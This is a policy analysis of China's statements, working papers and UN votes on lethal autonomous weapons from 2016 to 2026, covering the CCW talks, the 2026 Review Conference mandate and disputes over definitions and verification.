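# China's official positions on autonomous weapons and the prospects for verifiable mutual limits

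## Autonomous weapons, the Geneva talks and what a verifiable limit is

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Governments have met in Geneva since 2014 to discuss whether such weapons, which diplomats there call "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS), need their own rules. China has attended from the start. It said in 2016 that it favoured binding rules, and in 2022 it described a class of these weapons that it would ban. Russia and the United States have so far opposed opening treaty negotiations. A rule would do little to restrain any two of the three countries unless the third also signed, and even then each would wonder whether the others were complying.

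### From finding a target to attacking it

Before a weapon hits a target, a person or machine has to find possible targets, identify them, select one and engage it, which means firing at it or steering a weapon into it. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm institute SIPRI, treats identifying, selecting and engaging as the key functions of an autonomous weapon. Software can take over these functions one at a time, and it is often hard to tell from the outside how many it performs in a given weapon.

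Both armies in Ukraine use large numbers of small attack drones, which an operator steers by radio while watching live video from the drone's camera. Jamming breaks the radio link, and drones that lost it used to be wasted more often than not. With terminal guidance, the operator locks the software on to a target such as a truck, and the drone then tracks it and flies into it whether or not the radio still works. *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage*, an article from the Ukrainian news outlet Euromaidan Press, describes one such attack based on a video feed that Russian forces intercepted. According to Trench Art, a site that covers the war, Ukrainian units began using the technique on a large scale in 2025.

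*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a success rate of 10 to 20 percent for drones without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80 percent for drones with it, so one or two can do the work of eight or nine. The study draws on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, and manufacturers have an interest in reporting high success rates, but armies' purchases of the feature by the thousand suggest that it has some effect.

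In the truck example, a person found the target, judged it to be military and chose it. Software only flew the drone. The drone therefore does not meet the definition of an autonomous weapon, even though nobody could have stopped it in its last seconds.

Some of Ukraine's long-range drones go further. They navigate by comparing the ground below with stored satellite pictures, then switch from manual to autonomous control for the final approach, when software searches the video for military equipment, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026). A person still decides where to send the drone, but software does some of the identifying. Russia's Molniya, a cheap plywood drone with a declared range of up to 40 kilometres, normally needs an operator and a radio link. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected*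 (2026) describes a variant with only a camera and an onboard computer, and no control antenna, that navigates, searches for a target and makes its attack run alone. CSIS had found that systems in Ukraine typically did not perform the whole sequence by themselves and that people kept the decision to engage, but on the evidence of the Molniya variant, that finding is now out of date.

Jamming drives the move to autonomy. *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, points out that a drone that needs no link to its operator is immune to jamming. A rule requiring armies to keep the link open until impact would therefore take away their best defence against jamming, and every proposal for a limit faces this problem.

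### The Convention and its consensus rule

The Geneva talks take place under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The Convention itself contains only general provisions, and its five protocols contain the bans and restrictions. They cover weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. Any party may propose another protocol. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* lists 128 parties, including China, Russia and the United States. Iran and North Korea are not parties.

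Supporters of a new protocol usually point to the one on blinding lasers. UNODA notes that parties adopted it in 1995, before any army had used such a weapon. The precedent is relevant, but it makes their case look stronger than it is. Blinding lasers were a niche weapon that armies could do without, whereas autonomy can be added to almost any weapon and, according to the Ukrainian figures, multiplies its hits. None of the five protocols provides for inspectors, so the laser ban also offers no model for verification.

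Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts, open to all the parties, has done the work on autonomous weapons. In 2023 the parties gave it a mandate for 2024 to 2026 to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be binding. The group met for ten days a year and worked through successive drafts, known as the rolling text, by its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch. It adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to the chair's remarks in a published UN transcript of a preparatory meeting.

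It could do so only by consensus. In disarmament talks, a decision passes by consensus if no state formally objects, even if some states disagree with parts of it, as *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026) explains. A single objection can therefore block a proposal. At the 2021 review conference, Russia and Cuba blocked an Irish proposal merely to hold informal consultations on incendiary weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Countering Consensus Through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021). In 2024 the parties had to hold their whole annual meeting in informal mode after Russia demanded restrictions on observers, which Varella's *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (2024) describes as hostage-taking. Russia raised observer rights again on the opening day of the Seventh Review Conference, according to Arete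 News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). That conference closed on 21 November 2026 with two more years of drafting and no mandate to negotiate a treaty, JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports.

The consensus rule is partly habit. Rosert (2021), in *Majorities, Not Consensus*, traces it to 1980, when delegates adopted the Convention without a vote because they could not agree on how to vote. Rule 34 in CCW's *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) only refers decisions to Article 8 of the Convention and does not mention consensus. Rosert adds that the UN's lawyers advised in 1995 that the conference was free to choose another method. The conference has not done so. The expert group did not have that choice, because its 2023 mandate, reproduced in CCW's *Final report*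 (2025), states that it "shall conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus".

Ebo and Prizeman observe that under the consensus rule, states can hide behind the one delegation that objects, so fewer states appear to oppose a proposal than actually do. While Russia or the United States is blocking a negotiation, China never has to show whether it would have blocked it too. States frustrated by the rule can also negotiate elsewhere. Supporters of bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions did so, producing treaties in 1997 and 2008, and the General Assembly, where a majority suffices, adopted the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 after three states had blocked it. But China, Russia and the United States have stayed out of both the mine treaty and the cluster munitions treaty, and a majority cannot create a mutual limit between major powers that do not join.

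### Three duties and the weapon review

Existing law applies to autonomous weapons with or without a new treaty. The expert group agreed years ago that international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, covers them. Most of the debate concerns three duties under that law: distinction, proportionality and precautions. Under distinction, an army must distinguish civilians from fighters, and civilian objects from military ones, and direct its attacks only at fighters and military objects. Under proportionality, it may not attack where the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Under precautions, it must do what is feasible to confirm that the target is military, choose means and methods that spare civilians, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would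 be excessive.

Some of the judgements the law requires in an attack are harder to automate than others. Telling a tank from a bus is largely a matter of recognising shapes, which software does better every year. Weighing the likely deaths in a market against the value of destroying a vehicle parked beside it requires knowing how much that vehicle matters to the battle at that hour, which a camera cannot show. A drone with no radio link cannot receive an order to call off an attack, so it will stop only if its own software recognises the reason to.

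States are supposed to address these problems before they field a weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires each party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine, in what is called a weapon review, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. China is a party to the protocol, so this requirement binds it. The United States is not a party, but reviews its weapons under its own policy. Each state reviews its own weapons, and Article 36 does not oblige it to disclose the results. Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), an essay on the website of a law of war centre at West Point, finds that China offers very little visibility into its reviews and adds that other major powers also share little. A review may well keep an unlawful weapon out of service,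 but it gives rivals no way to confirm that it has.

### Who speaks for China

The foreign ministry makes most of China's official statements on autonomous weapons. Its Department of Arms Control handles the policy, and China's ambassador for disarmament affairs in Geneva presents it to other governments. The defence ministry comments separately, through spokespeople at its press conferences. Neither ministry commands the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which takes its orders from the Communist Party's Central Military Commission. Diplomats' statements about human control are therefore good evidence of what China is willing to say officially, but weaker evidence of what the PLA has told its engineers to build.

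The form of a statement matters as much as the speaker. A working paper is a text that a government writes and files for other delegations to read. China filed one of the nineteen that states and organisations submitted for the annual meeting of November 2025. A government can amend or drop its working paper without breaking a promise, but the paper is usually the best guide to what the government means by its terms, because officials draft it more carefully than a speech.

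A vote in the General Assembly puts each state's position on record. Assembly resolutions are generally recommendations, however, so a vote in favour commits a state to little. Ebo and Prizeman point out that a state can even join consensus on the text of a treaty and never join the treaty. A state that signs a treaty must not defeat its purpose, but only ratification binds the state to the terms. China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but neither China nor the United States has ratified it.

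### When a limit is mutual and verifiable

Two rivals have reason to want a limit when each would rather both held back than both went ahead. There are at least two reasons to think this is true of China and the United States on autonomous weapons. First, the weapons spread. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, a June 2026 paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, warns that armed groups and criminal organisations will use them, which would benefit neither country. Second, they act fast. If drones from two navies met in the Taiwan Strait and one fired by mistake, the other side's drones might fire back before either capital knew what had happened, and this could draw a government into a war it did not want.

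The trouble is that each rival would do better still if only the other held back. An army that kept to a limit while its enemy cheated might find itself flying drones that mostly miss against drones that mostly hit. So neither side can rest on the other's word, and any proposal has to face three questions:

1. Do both sides accept the rule?
2. Can each side see a breach by the other?
3. Can it see the breach early enough to matter?

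Two governments have accepted the same limit only if they understand it the same way. Both could sign a text requiring "human control" while one takes it to mean that a person approves each strike and the other that a commander set the mission the day before. Each would then honestly report that it was complying, even though they were following different rules.

Whether a breach can be detected depends on what the rule limits. The first American and Soviet limits on nuclear missiles, in the 1970s, covered things that satellites could count, such as silos. Satellites cannot see targeting software. The wreckage of the Molniya variant does offer a clue, because it has no control antenna. But a drone that keeps its antenna looks the same whether or not it needs the operator's approval to attack.

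Verification also depends on timing. Cold War arms controllers accepted that they would miss some violations, but they wanted to detect any large enough to change the military balance, and to do so in time to respond. A missile silo takes months to dig, so a satellite that passes overhead every few days gives ample warning. If drones already carry the necessary cameras and computers, a software update could turn a permitted fleet into a prohibited one, and the other side might not learn of the change until the drones attacked.

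## What Chinese officials have said and how China has voted, 2016 to 2026

In December 2016 Chinese diplomats wrote that China supported a binding protocol on autonomous weapons. China still supported a binding instrument in October 2025, but only "when the conditions are mature". In September 2026, as governments prepared to decide whether to start treaty negotiations, China's delegates spoke twice on the subject without mentioning a treaty. China abstained on the General Assembly's 2023, 2024 and 2025 resolutions on autonomous weapons.

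### From a protocol on use to a narrow ban

In its *Position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016), China proposed a protocol on the use of LAWS, "similar to the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons", to fill what it called a legal gap. It doubted that such weapons could tell soldiers from civilians, said they could not make proportionate decisions, and expected difficulty in holding anyone accountable for their use. It argued that weapon reviews would not solve these problems because reviews vary from state to state and their results are not binding. It also expected autonomous weapons to make wars cheaper and therefore more frequent, and it asked states to use them with caution until governments found a solution.

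The first point in the same paper makes a protocol harder to reach. The diplomats called agreement on definition and scope "the precondition and basis" for discussing anything else. Governments would have to agree on how to measure levels of autonomy, where automation and remote control end and autonomy begins, and what role humans must play. The diplomats wanted a strict definition of that role and rejected "human judgement" and "meaningful human control" as too vague. They also said that most states denied such weapons existed. China therefore gave up very little in 2016 by supporting a protocol on weapons that had no agreed definition and that few governments admitted to having.

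In April 2018 China gave the expert group its own definition of lethal autonomous weapons, a list of five characteristics. Its delegation also announced that it wanted a protocol banning the use, but not the development, of fully autonomous lethal weapons. China's support for a ban had become more concrete, but it covered fewer weapons and activities than before.

China's next paper, in December 2021, covered military uses of AI in general. Li Song, then China's ambassador for disarmament affairs, presented it to the Sixth Review Conference as China's first proposal on the subject and the first of its kind under the Convention, according to Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. The passages Xinhua quoted call in general terms for governments to seek consensus through dialogue, build an effective governance regime and prevent an arms race. Li was more pointed at the conference, saying, "Countries,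 especially great powers, should exercise restraint in developing AI weapon systems," according to the South China Morning Post. This went further than China's 2018 position by addressing development, but a call for restraint is much weaker than a ban.

Li also said that China opposed using AI to seek "absolute military superiority". Chinese officials used the phrase again in 2024 and 2026. It is probably aimed at the United States, which a senior Chinese official accused in October 2026 of pursuing "absolute strategic superiority" through its nuclear alliances.

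China's 2022 working paper split autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" systems, which a treaty would ban, and "acceptable" ones, which each state would regulate for itself. A system is unacceptable only if it has all five of the paper's listed characteristics, as Gerald Mako explains in an essay for the Lieber Institute. The ban would therefore cover far fewer weapons than China seemed to envisage in its 2016 paper. China had argued then that states' own reviews could not deal with the concerns these weapons raised, but its 2022 proposal left most of the weapons to national regulation.

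### The condition on a treaty

In October 2023 President Xi Jinping launched a Global AI Governance Initiative, which asks all countries, "especially major Powers", to be prudent in military uses of AI and always keep it under human control. China repeated this in May 2024, when the UN Secretary-General collected governments' views on autonomous weapons. The United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) reproduces China's reply, which sets out its position in four points.

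First, China wants the talks to stay in the Convention and to run by consensus. Its diplomats warned that "any hasty attempt to start over again" elsewhere could undo what states had already agreed. Second, China still demands definitions, and now sets out an explicit order of work. It says governments should agree on key elements and technical characteristics, and on that basis design measures and negotiate a binding instrument. China also insisted on keeping the word "lethal", while other states argued that whether a weapon kills depends on how an army uses it.

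On the third point, the law, China differs from Russia, which holds that existing international humanitarian law is enough. China's diplomats wrote that there was still "considerable uncertainty" about that, for example about whether such weapons could discriminate and make proportionate decisions on a battlefield. The fourth point restates the two classes of weapon from 2022. The diplomats wrote that blanket bans would undermine legitimate defence and that "consideration should be given" to a legal instrument against the unacceptable class, a more cautious phrase than the "supports" of 2016.

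In October 2024 China's delegation told the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee, that a binding instrument was necessary "when conditions are ripe" (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Statement of the Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Discussion on Conventional Weapons*, 2024). A year later the phrase was "when the conditions are mature", probably a translation of the same Chinese words (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons*, 2025). The delegation added that "prior to this" states should seek consensus on "working characterisations and the scope of the regulation", whereas in 2024 it had hoped for agreement on "definition, characterization and scope". States can revise a working characterisation later, so it should be easier to agree on than a definition. China may have lowered its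 threshold a little, or its drafters may have picked up the expert group's vocabulary.

A month later, China (2025) did not mention a binding instrument in its working paper for the Convention's annual meeting. The paper is dated 27 November, two weeks after the meeting closed. The meeting had skipped its general debate and finished in 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will (2025), a group that monitors disarmament talks, so a paper was the obvious way to put a position on the record. China backed further discussions in the expert group, "with a view to achieving substantive progress as soon as possible". It listed its papers on military AI and on AI ethics but left out its 2022 proposal for a ban. These omissions are weak evidence of a change in position, because the paper covers the whole Convention and gives more space to clearing mines than to autonomous weapons. Also on 27 November,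 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a white paper on arms control that treated military AI, along with outer space and cyberspace, as a field in need of international governance.

### Votes in the General Assembly

UN members vote on disarmament resolutions twice, first in the First Committee, to which they all belong, and then in the full General Assembly, usually in December. The table gives the Assembly's votes on autonomous weapons for 2023 to 2025 and the committee's vote for 2026.

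| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | China | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023, resolution 78/241 | 152 | 4 | 11 | abstained | for | against |
| December 2024, resolution 79/62 | 166 | 3 | 15 | abstained | for | against |
| December 2025, resolution 80/57 | 164 | 6 | 7 | abstained | against | against |
| October 2026, First Committee | 163 | 5 | 9 | did not vote against | against | against |

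China's worry about rival forums could explain its first two abstentions. The 2023 resolution asked the Secretary-General for a report, to which China then contributed, and the 2024 resolution set up consultations in New York, outside the Convention. That worry does not explain the third abstention, because the 2025 resolution called for the Convention's own expert group to finish its elements before the 2026 Review Conference. China abstained on it in the First Committee on 6 November, when 156 states voted in favour, and again in the full Assembly. The more likely reason is that the resolution also pressed for urgent action on a binding instrument, while China's own condition contains no timetable.

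The 2026 resolution went further and called on the Convention to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Magnus Løvold, who favours a treaty and follows the talks closely in his newsletter, names the five opponents as Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States, but does not name the nine states that abstained (*AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026). China therefore either abstained again, did not vote, or voted for negotiations for the first time. A vote in favour would be a real change of position, and no Chinese statement from those weeks suggests one.

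These votes are a rough guide to what a government would accept. The United States voted for the first two resolutions even though it opposed a treaty, then voted against the 2025 resolution. Since then, China has looked more favourable to regulation than the United States, although China's own vote has not changed.

China did vote for a separate resolution on AI in the military domain, which the Assembly adopted in December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. Russia and North Korea voted against. The resolution affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, so China could support it without making any commitment about particular weapons.

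### The summits on responsible military AI

The sponsors of that resolution, the Netherlands and South Korea, had also started a series of summits outside the UN on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. China endorsed the call to action from the first summit, held in The Hague in February 2023, but did not endorse the next two texts.

The second summit, held in Seoul in September 2024, produced a non-binding "Blueprint for Action". Nearly 100 countries attended, according to Fortune (2024), and about 60 adopted the text, including the United States, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*. The blueprint called for military AI to comply with national and international law and for people to keep control of all actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons. Commentators thought the nuclear clause was why China did not adopt the text. Two months later, however, Xi and President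 Biden jointly affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China could evidently accept the principle, at least in a narrower sentence drafted with Washington.

At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, the United States joined China in declining to endorse the declaration. The 20 points presented to officials from 85 countries included human oversight of AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and training, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026). Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* attributes the American refusal to a fear that international rules would erode the country's technical lead and a preference for writing rules with allies.

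China's reasons are harder to determine, because the proposed principles resemble what Chinese officials say. Sun Xiaobo, who heads the foreign ministry's arms control department, told the First Committee in October 2026 that people must remain "the ultimate responsible actors" and that weapons must remain under human control, according to China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026). Sun also wanted the UN to have a role in developing the rules. A preference for the UN would explain China's refusals in Seoul and A Coruña, but China had endorsed the Hague text despite any such preference. By 2026, neither of the two countries would sign even a voluntary text on military AI that the other had helped to discuss, and a binding one on weapons would commit them to much more.

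### The 2026 Review Conference and its mandate

In early September 2026 China joined the consensus on the expert group's final report, as did Russia and the United States. The report contains a characterisation of LAWS, elements on prohibitions and regulations, and a requirement for human judgment and control. But a few delegations had important paragraphs deleted in the last days. The following week the parties met to prepare for the Review Conference.

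On 7 September, the first day of the conference, China's delegate supported new rules for emerging technologies and hoped that the parties would agree on a "commonly acceptable plan of work" for the next stage, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026), an automatic transcript. The next day, according to that day's United Nations transcript, China welcomed the report, supported the "continuous development of rules" within the Convention, and expected the conference to reach "a mutually acceptable mandate" through "consensus-based negotiations". Those negotiations are about the mandate, and China did not say whether the mandate should be to negotiate a treaty. Speech recognition errors make single words in these transcripts unreliable, but the two statements agree with each other.

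Other governments were more specific. Sri Lanka asked for an explicit mandate to negotiate a binding instrument, New Zealand wanted to move from deliberation to negotiation, and Austria argued that another mandate merely to deliberate would settle nothing. France, more cautiously, proposed a mandate "to discuss a future instrument". Russia wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion and saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. The United States asked for a mandate that built on the report, which it praised for showing how existing law applies. China was closer to Austria in wanting new rules, but on procedure it sounded more like Russia, which also asked for a mandate "acceptable to all".

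Two proposals for a treaty mandate followed in October. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiation in 2027, with a draft protocol ready the same year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador chairing the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end. The seven countries did not specify what the protocol would prohibit and asked only that negotiators build on the expert group's conclusions.

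The conference opened on 16 November, and a clear majority backed Schialer's plan early in the week. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how the text then changed in closed meetings. By Thursday evening its main provisions were all in square brackets, which mark wording that states have not agreed. The alternatives included "consider and formulate" for "negotiate" and "instrument or instruments" for "protocol". On Friday the term "framework protocol" appeared, which few delegates seemed able to explain. During the night the supporters of a treaty gave up the word "protocol" as well. At around two in the morning the text on the screen was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".

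Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three neither was in the text. The adopted mandate is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. According to Jurist, the expert group will draft the text and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and the parties will decide only after the drafting is over. The group previously worked on elements of an instrument and will now draft the instrument itself. The mandate does not require it to include any prohibition, and every party can veto the content and the legal form. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called the mandate a significant step forward, while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

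Løvold blames Russia and the United States, as do Jurist and *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), a report by the Singapore broadcaster CNA. None of the accounts of the final bargaining gives China a role. China joined the consensus on the final text, and there is no public evidence that it either resisted or argued for the word "negotiate". Campaigners were counting supporters all week and had every reason to publicise a major power's backing or obstruction, so the Chinese delegation most likely did little of either in those last hours and was ready to accept whatever Russia and the United States accepted.

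### What would count as mature

No Chinese official has said how to judge when conditions are mature. Read literally, the October 2025 statement requires two prior agreements, on a working characterisation and on the scope of regulation. Agreement on a characterisation has arguably existed since September 2026, when China joined the consensus on the expert group's report and then welcomed it. This agreement is loose, because the group recommended its elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", and any state can reopen them.

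Agreement on scope is further away, because China would ban only weapons with all five characteristics and most supporters of a treaty want to prohibit more. If China means only that states must agree on some scope, a compromise could meet its condition, but if it means its own scope, the condition may never be met.

By August 2026, before the report was final, more than 70 states had declared themselves willing to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), the coalition campaigning for a treaty. Several governments had also told the Secretary-General in 2024 that negotiations could begin without an exact definition, and some expected to agree on one while drafting specific prohibitions. They reason that diplomats settle what a term covers when something depends on it. There is also a case for China's approach of settling definitions first, because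 governments that start negotiating without knowing which weapons are covered may find halfway through that the text bans something they rely on, and walk out. But a precondition that needs consensus gives each state a veto before the talks begin, in addition to the one it would have during them.

China may also have a third condition in mind, that the other major powers take part. Its formula has never included this, but China insists on consensus and on the Convention, and Mako observes that it favours the expert group because the major powers sit in it. This would be a reasonable condition for a mutual limit, but it would also mean that conditions cannot mature until Washington and Moscow change their minds, and that until then China can support a treaty without giving anything up.

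Mako concluded in March 2026 that the formula lets China voice humanitarian principles while keeping room for the PLA's plans, and predicted that the formula would not change that year. No known Chinese statement from then to the end of the conference contradicts the prediction. In China's favour, it is a party to all five of the Convention's protocols, including the one on blinding lasers that it proposes as a model, and it still speaks of new rules, while Russia and the United States speak of existing law. China will find it harder to leave the formula undefined during the drafting in 2027 and 2028. If it considers the September characterisation an adequate basis for negotiation, it can say so at the expert group's first session without conceding anything on scope.

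## Which weapons the rules would cover

In September 2026 the expert group agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons, after working for years without one. China joined the consensus, although the text contains almost none of the distinctions between weapons that it had asked for in 2022. The text keeps the word "lethal", which China and the United States insisted on and most other states wanted to drop. These choices matter because prohibitions in a future instrument would not apply to weapons outside its definition.

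### Four definitions

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) asked the expert group to concentrate on "autonomous weapons platforms with a lethal mission payload". The weapon must be able to kill, and its autonomy must serve what the paper called the killing chain: observation, orientation, decision and action. An autonomous drone used only for reconnaissance therefore falls outside the definition. The paper argued that much of the technology also has civilian uses and that broader talks would make agreement harder.

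The reconnaissance example is not clear-cut, because gathering intelligence is a form of observation, the first link in the chain. A drone that finds a column of tanks by itself and sends the coordinates to an artillery battery has arguably begun the attack. China would probably still leave it out of the rules because it carries no warhead.

The American definition comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. As DefenseScoop (2023) quotes it, an autonomous weapon can, once activated, "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version said "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed the change, but the new directive defines an operator as a person, so the meaning is the same. The definition depends on what the operator does, however sophisticated the software is. It includes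 "operator-supervised" weapons, which a person can override but which do not wait for permission to fire. A weapon that attacks only targets an operator has selected is "semi-autonomous".

The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* excludes mines, unguided munitions, unarmed drones, and munitions that an operator steers by laser or wire, but it covers the use of "lethal or non-lethal, kinetic or non-kinetic, force".

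The Red Cross's 2021 position defines autonomous weapons more briefly, as weapons that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". Once someone launches or switches on such a weapon, it strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a target profile, a general description such as the shape and heat of a tank. The user does not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. This is the widest of the four definitions because it covers any weapon that its own sensors set off, however crude.

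The expert group kept changing its definition of a lethal autonomous weapon until the last week. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the chair's draft of 18 December, defined it as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components that could "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator's intervention. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an essay on an international law blog, quotes the final version, paragraph 25 of the report. The components must now be "operating together", and the combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", and of doing so "in a way that results in loss of life", without intervention from "a human being operating the system".

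The essay argues that the new phrase, "operating together", is looser than the old one, "functionally integrated". A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the station was not part of the weapon under the old wording. In a network of radars, computers and launchers, one radar may find a target, another may confirm it, and the roles may change from one attack to the next, so nobody could list the parts of the weapon in advance. The chair told delegates that the new phrase meant the same as the old one. He is right about a single drone, but for a network the essay's reading is at least as natural as his.

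### The dispute over "lethal"

According to Bruun and colleagues, China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted in 2025 on keeping "lethal" in the description, pointing out that the word was in the expert group's mandate and title. China's diplomats had given a fuller reason in 2022, writing that the Convention was never meant to prohibit all conventional weapons and that moving the discussion away from lethality would go against its goal.

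Most states see killing as an effect of how an army uses a weapon, and they feared that rules limited to lethal weapons would leave a loophole for weapons that wound people or destroy objects. Panama's delegate pointed out in August 2026 that international humanitarian law protects civilians from injury as well as death, and also protects their property.

China's argument about the Convention's goal is weak. The treaty's full title refers to weapons that may be "excessively injurious", and the blinding laser protocol, China's own model for a ban, prohibits a weapon that blinds people without killing them. An autonomous weapon that blinded people would fall outside a definition limited to lethal weapons. The American position is no easier to defend on technical grounds, since the Pentagon applies its own directive to non-lethal force and the United States evidently wants international rules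 to have a narrower scope than its own.

The compromise kept "lethal" and added a clause, which the Red Cross had suggested, saying that a weapon still counts if an army can use it without killing anyone. Israel and the United States initially supported it. On 31 August 2026, South Korea again proposed adding lethal force to the opening sentence, to satisfy delegations that thought the text too broad, according to the United Nations transcript of the meeting. Ireland objected that this would upset the balance, and New Zealand warned that it could conflict with the new clause. The same month, the Red Cross had asked governments not to weaken or narrow the description, in ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Four days after South Korea's proposal, the group adopted an opening sentence that included "loss of life" and kept the clause on non-lethal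 uses.

How much the added words exclude depends on how governments read them. Before the adoption, the chair put on record an understanding that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended and whatever its main job is, according to a United Nations machine transcript. The group had considered proposals based on design or primary function and had not adopted them. On this reading, an attack drone would still be covered even if its operators sent it against an empty warehouse. Nearly any weapon that can wreck a truck can also kill the driver, so "lethal" would exclude only weapons such as radio jammers, dazzling lasers and nets for catching small drones.

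A government that wanted the rules to cover fewer weapons could argue that a weapon built to destroy radars does not engage targets "in a way that results in loss of life". The chair's statement is good evidence against that argument, but it is not in the paragraph, and the group that drafts an instrument in 2027 and 2028 is free to renegotiate the wording.

### Identify, select and engage

States also disagreed on whether the rules should cover weapons that "identify, select and engage" targets or those that "select and engage" them. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to include "identify", arguing that a weapon cannot select a target it has not identified, and that without the word the talks might spread to ordinary guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and the United Kingdom replied that selecting already includes identifying, and that a separate requirement could make the scope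 too narrow. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that the draft the chair presented in January 2026 restored "identify".

The three-function test could fail to cover a weapon if another system identifies the targets. For example, a surveillance aircraft's software might classify twenty vehicles as hostile, and a missile might then choose which of them to hit. The missile alone only selects and engages, but paragraph 25 treats weapons and other components as one combination, so the aircraft's software and the missile count together.

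It treats guided missiles differently. A weapon still counts as autonomous if people tell it only what kind of target to look for, but not if they have chosen the specific target or a "specific group of targets". The chair explained that the people planning or carrying out the attack must have determined such a group themselves, for example a particular formation. "Any tank in this valley" is a class of targets, so a weapon that searches the valley and decides which tanks to attack falls within the description.

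Bangladesh and the Red Cross preferred "group of specific targets", which would have made it clearer that a person had picked each one. Ireland argued that an operator's judgement about a target becomes less reliable the longer a weapon flies and the further it travels, so a missile that hits its chosen target in thirty seconds and a drone that arrives two hours later should not get the same exemption. Brazil proposed words to tie the exemption to the time and circumstances of the attack, and Germany, Ireland and New Zealand were sympathetic. The proposal has merit, because a bus carrying soldiers when the operator selects it may be carrying schoolchildren by the time the weapon arrives.

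### China's distinctions by type, purpose and target

The 2022 paper also asked the expert group to distinguish between remote-controlled, automatic and autonomous weapons, between offensive and defensive ones, and between those aimed at equipment and those aimed at people. It said this would make the discussions "more scientific and accurate" and help developing countries in particular to understand the technology. It did not define any of the categories.

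In ordinary usage, a person steers and fires a remote-controlled weapon, while an automatic one reacts in a fixed way to a set trigger. Since 2016, China has been raising the question of where "automatic" ends and "autonomous" begins. If automatic weapons are a separate class, an army can keep its older systems, and perhaps some new ones with simple software, out of any new rule. The distinction doesn't matter under the American and Red Cross definitions, which depend only on whether a person intervenes. That is the better test for protecting civilians, because a crude weapon that fires at anything warm is more dangerous to them than a sophisticated one that can tell a soldier from a farmer.

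China's case for separating defensive weapons is stronger, because a ship under missile attack has seconds to respond. But whether a weapon is defensive depends more on the army's purpose than on the weapon itself. The same air defence battery can protect a port or an invasion force, and an inspector could not tell which by examining the launcher.

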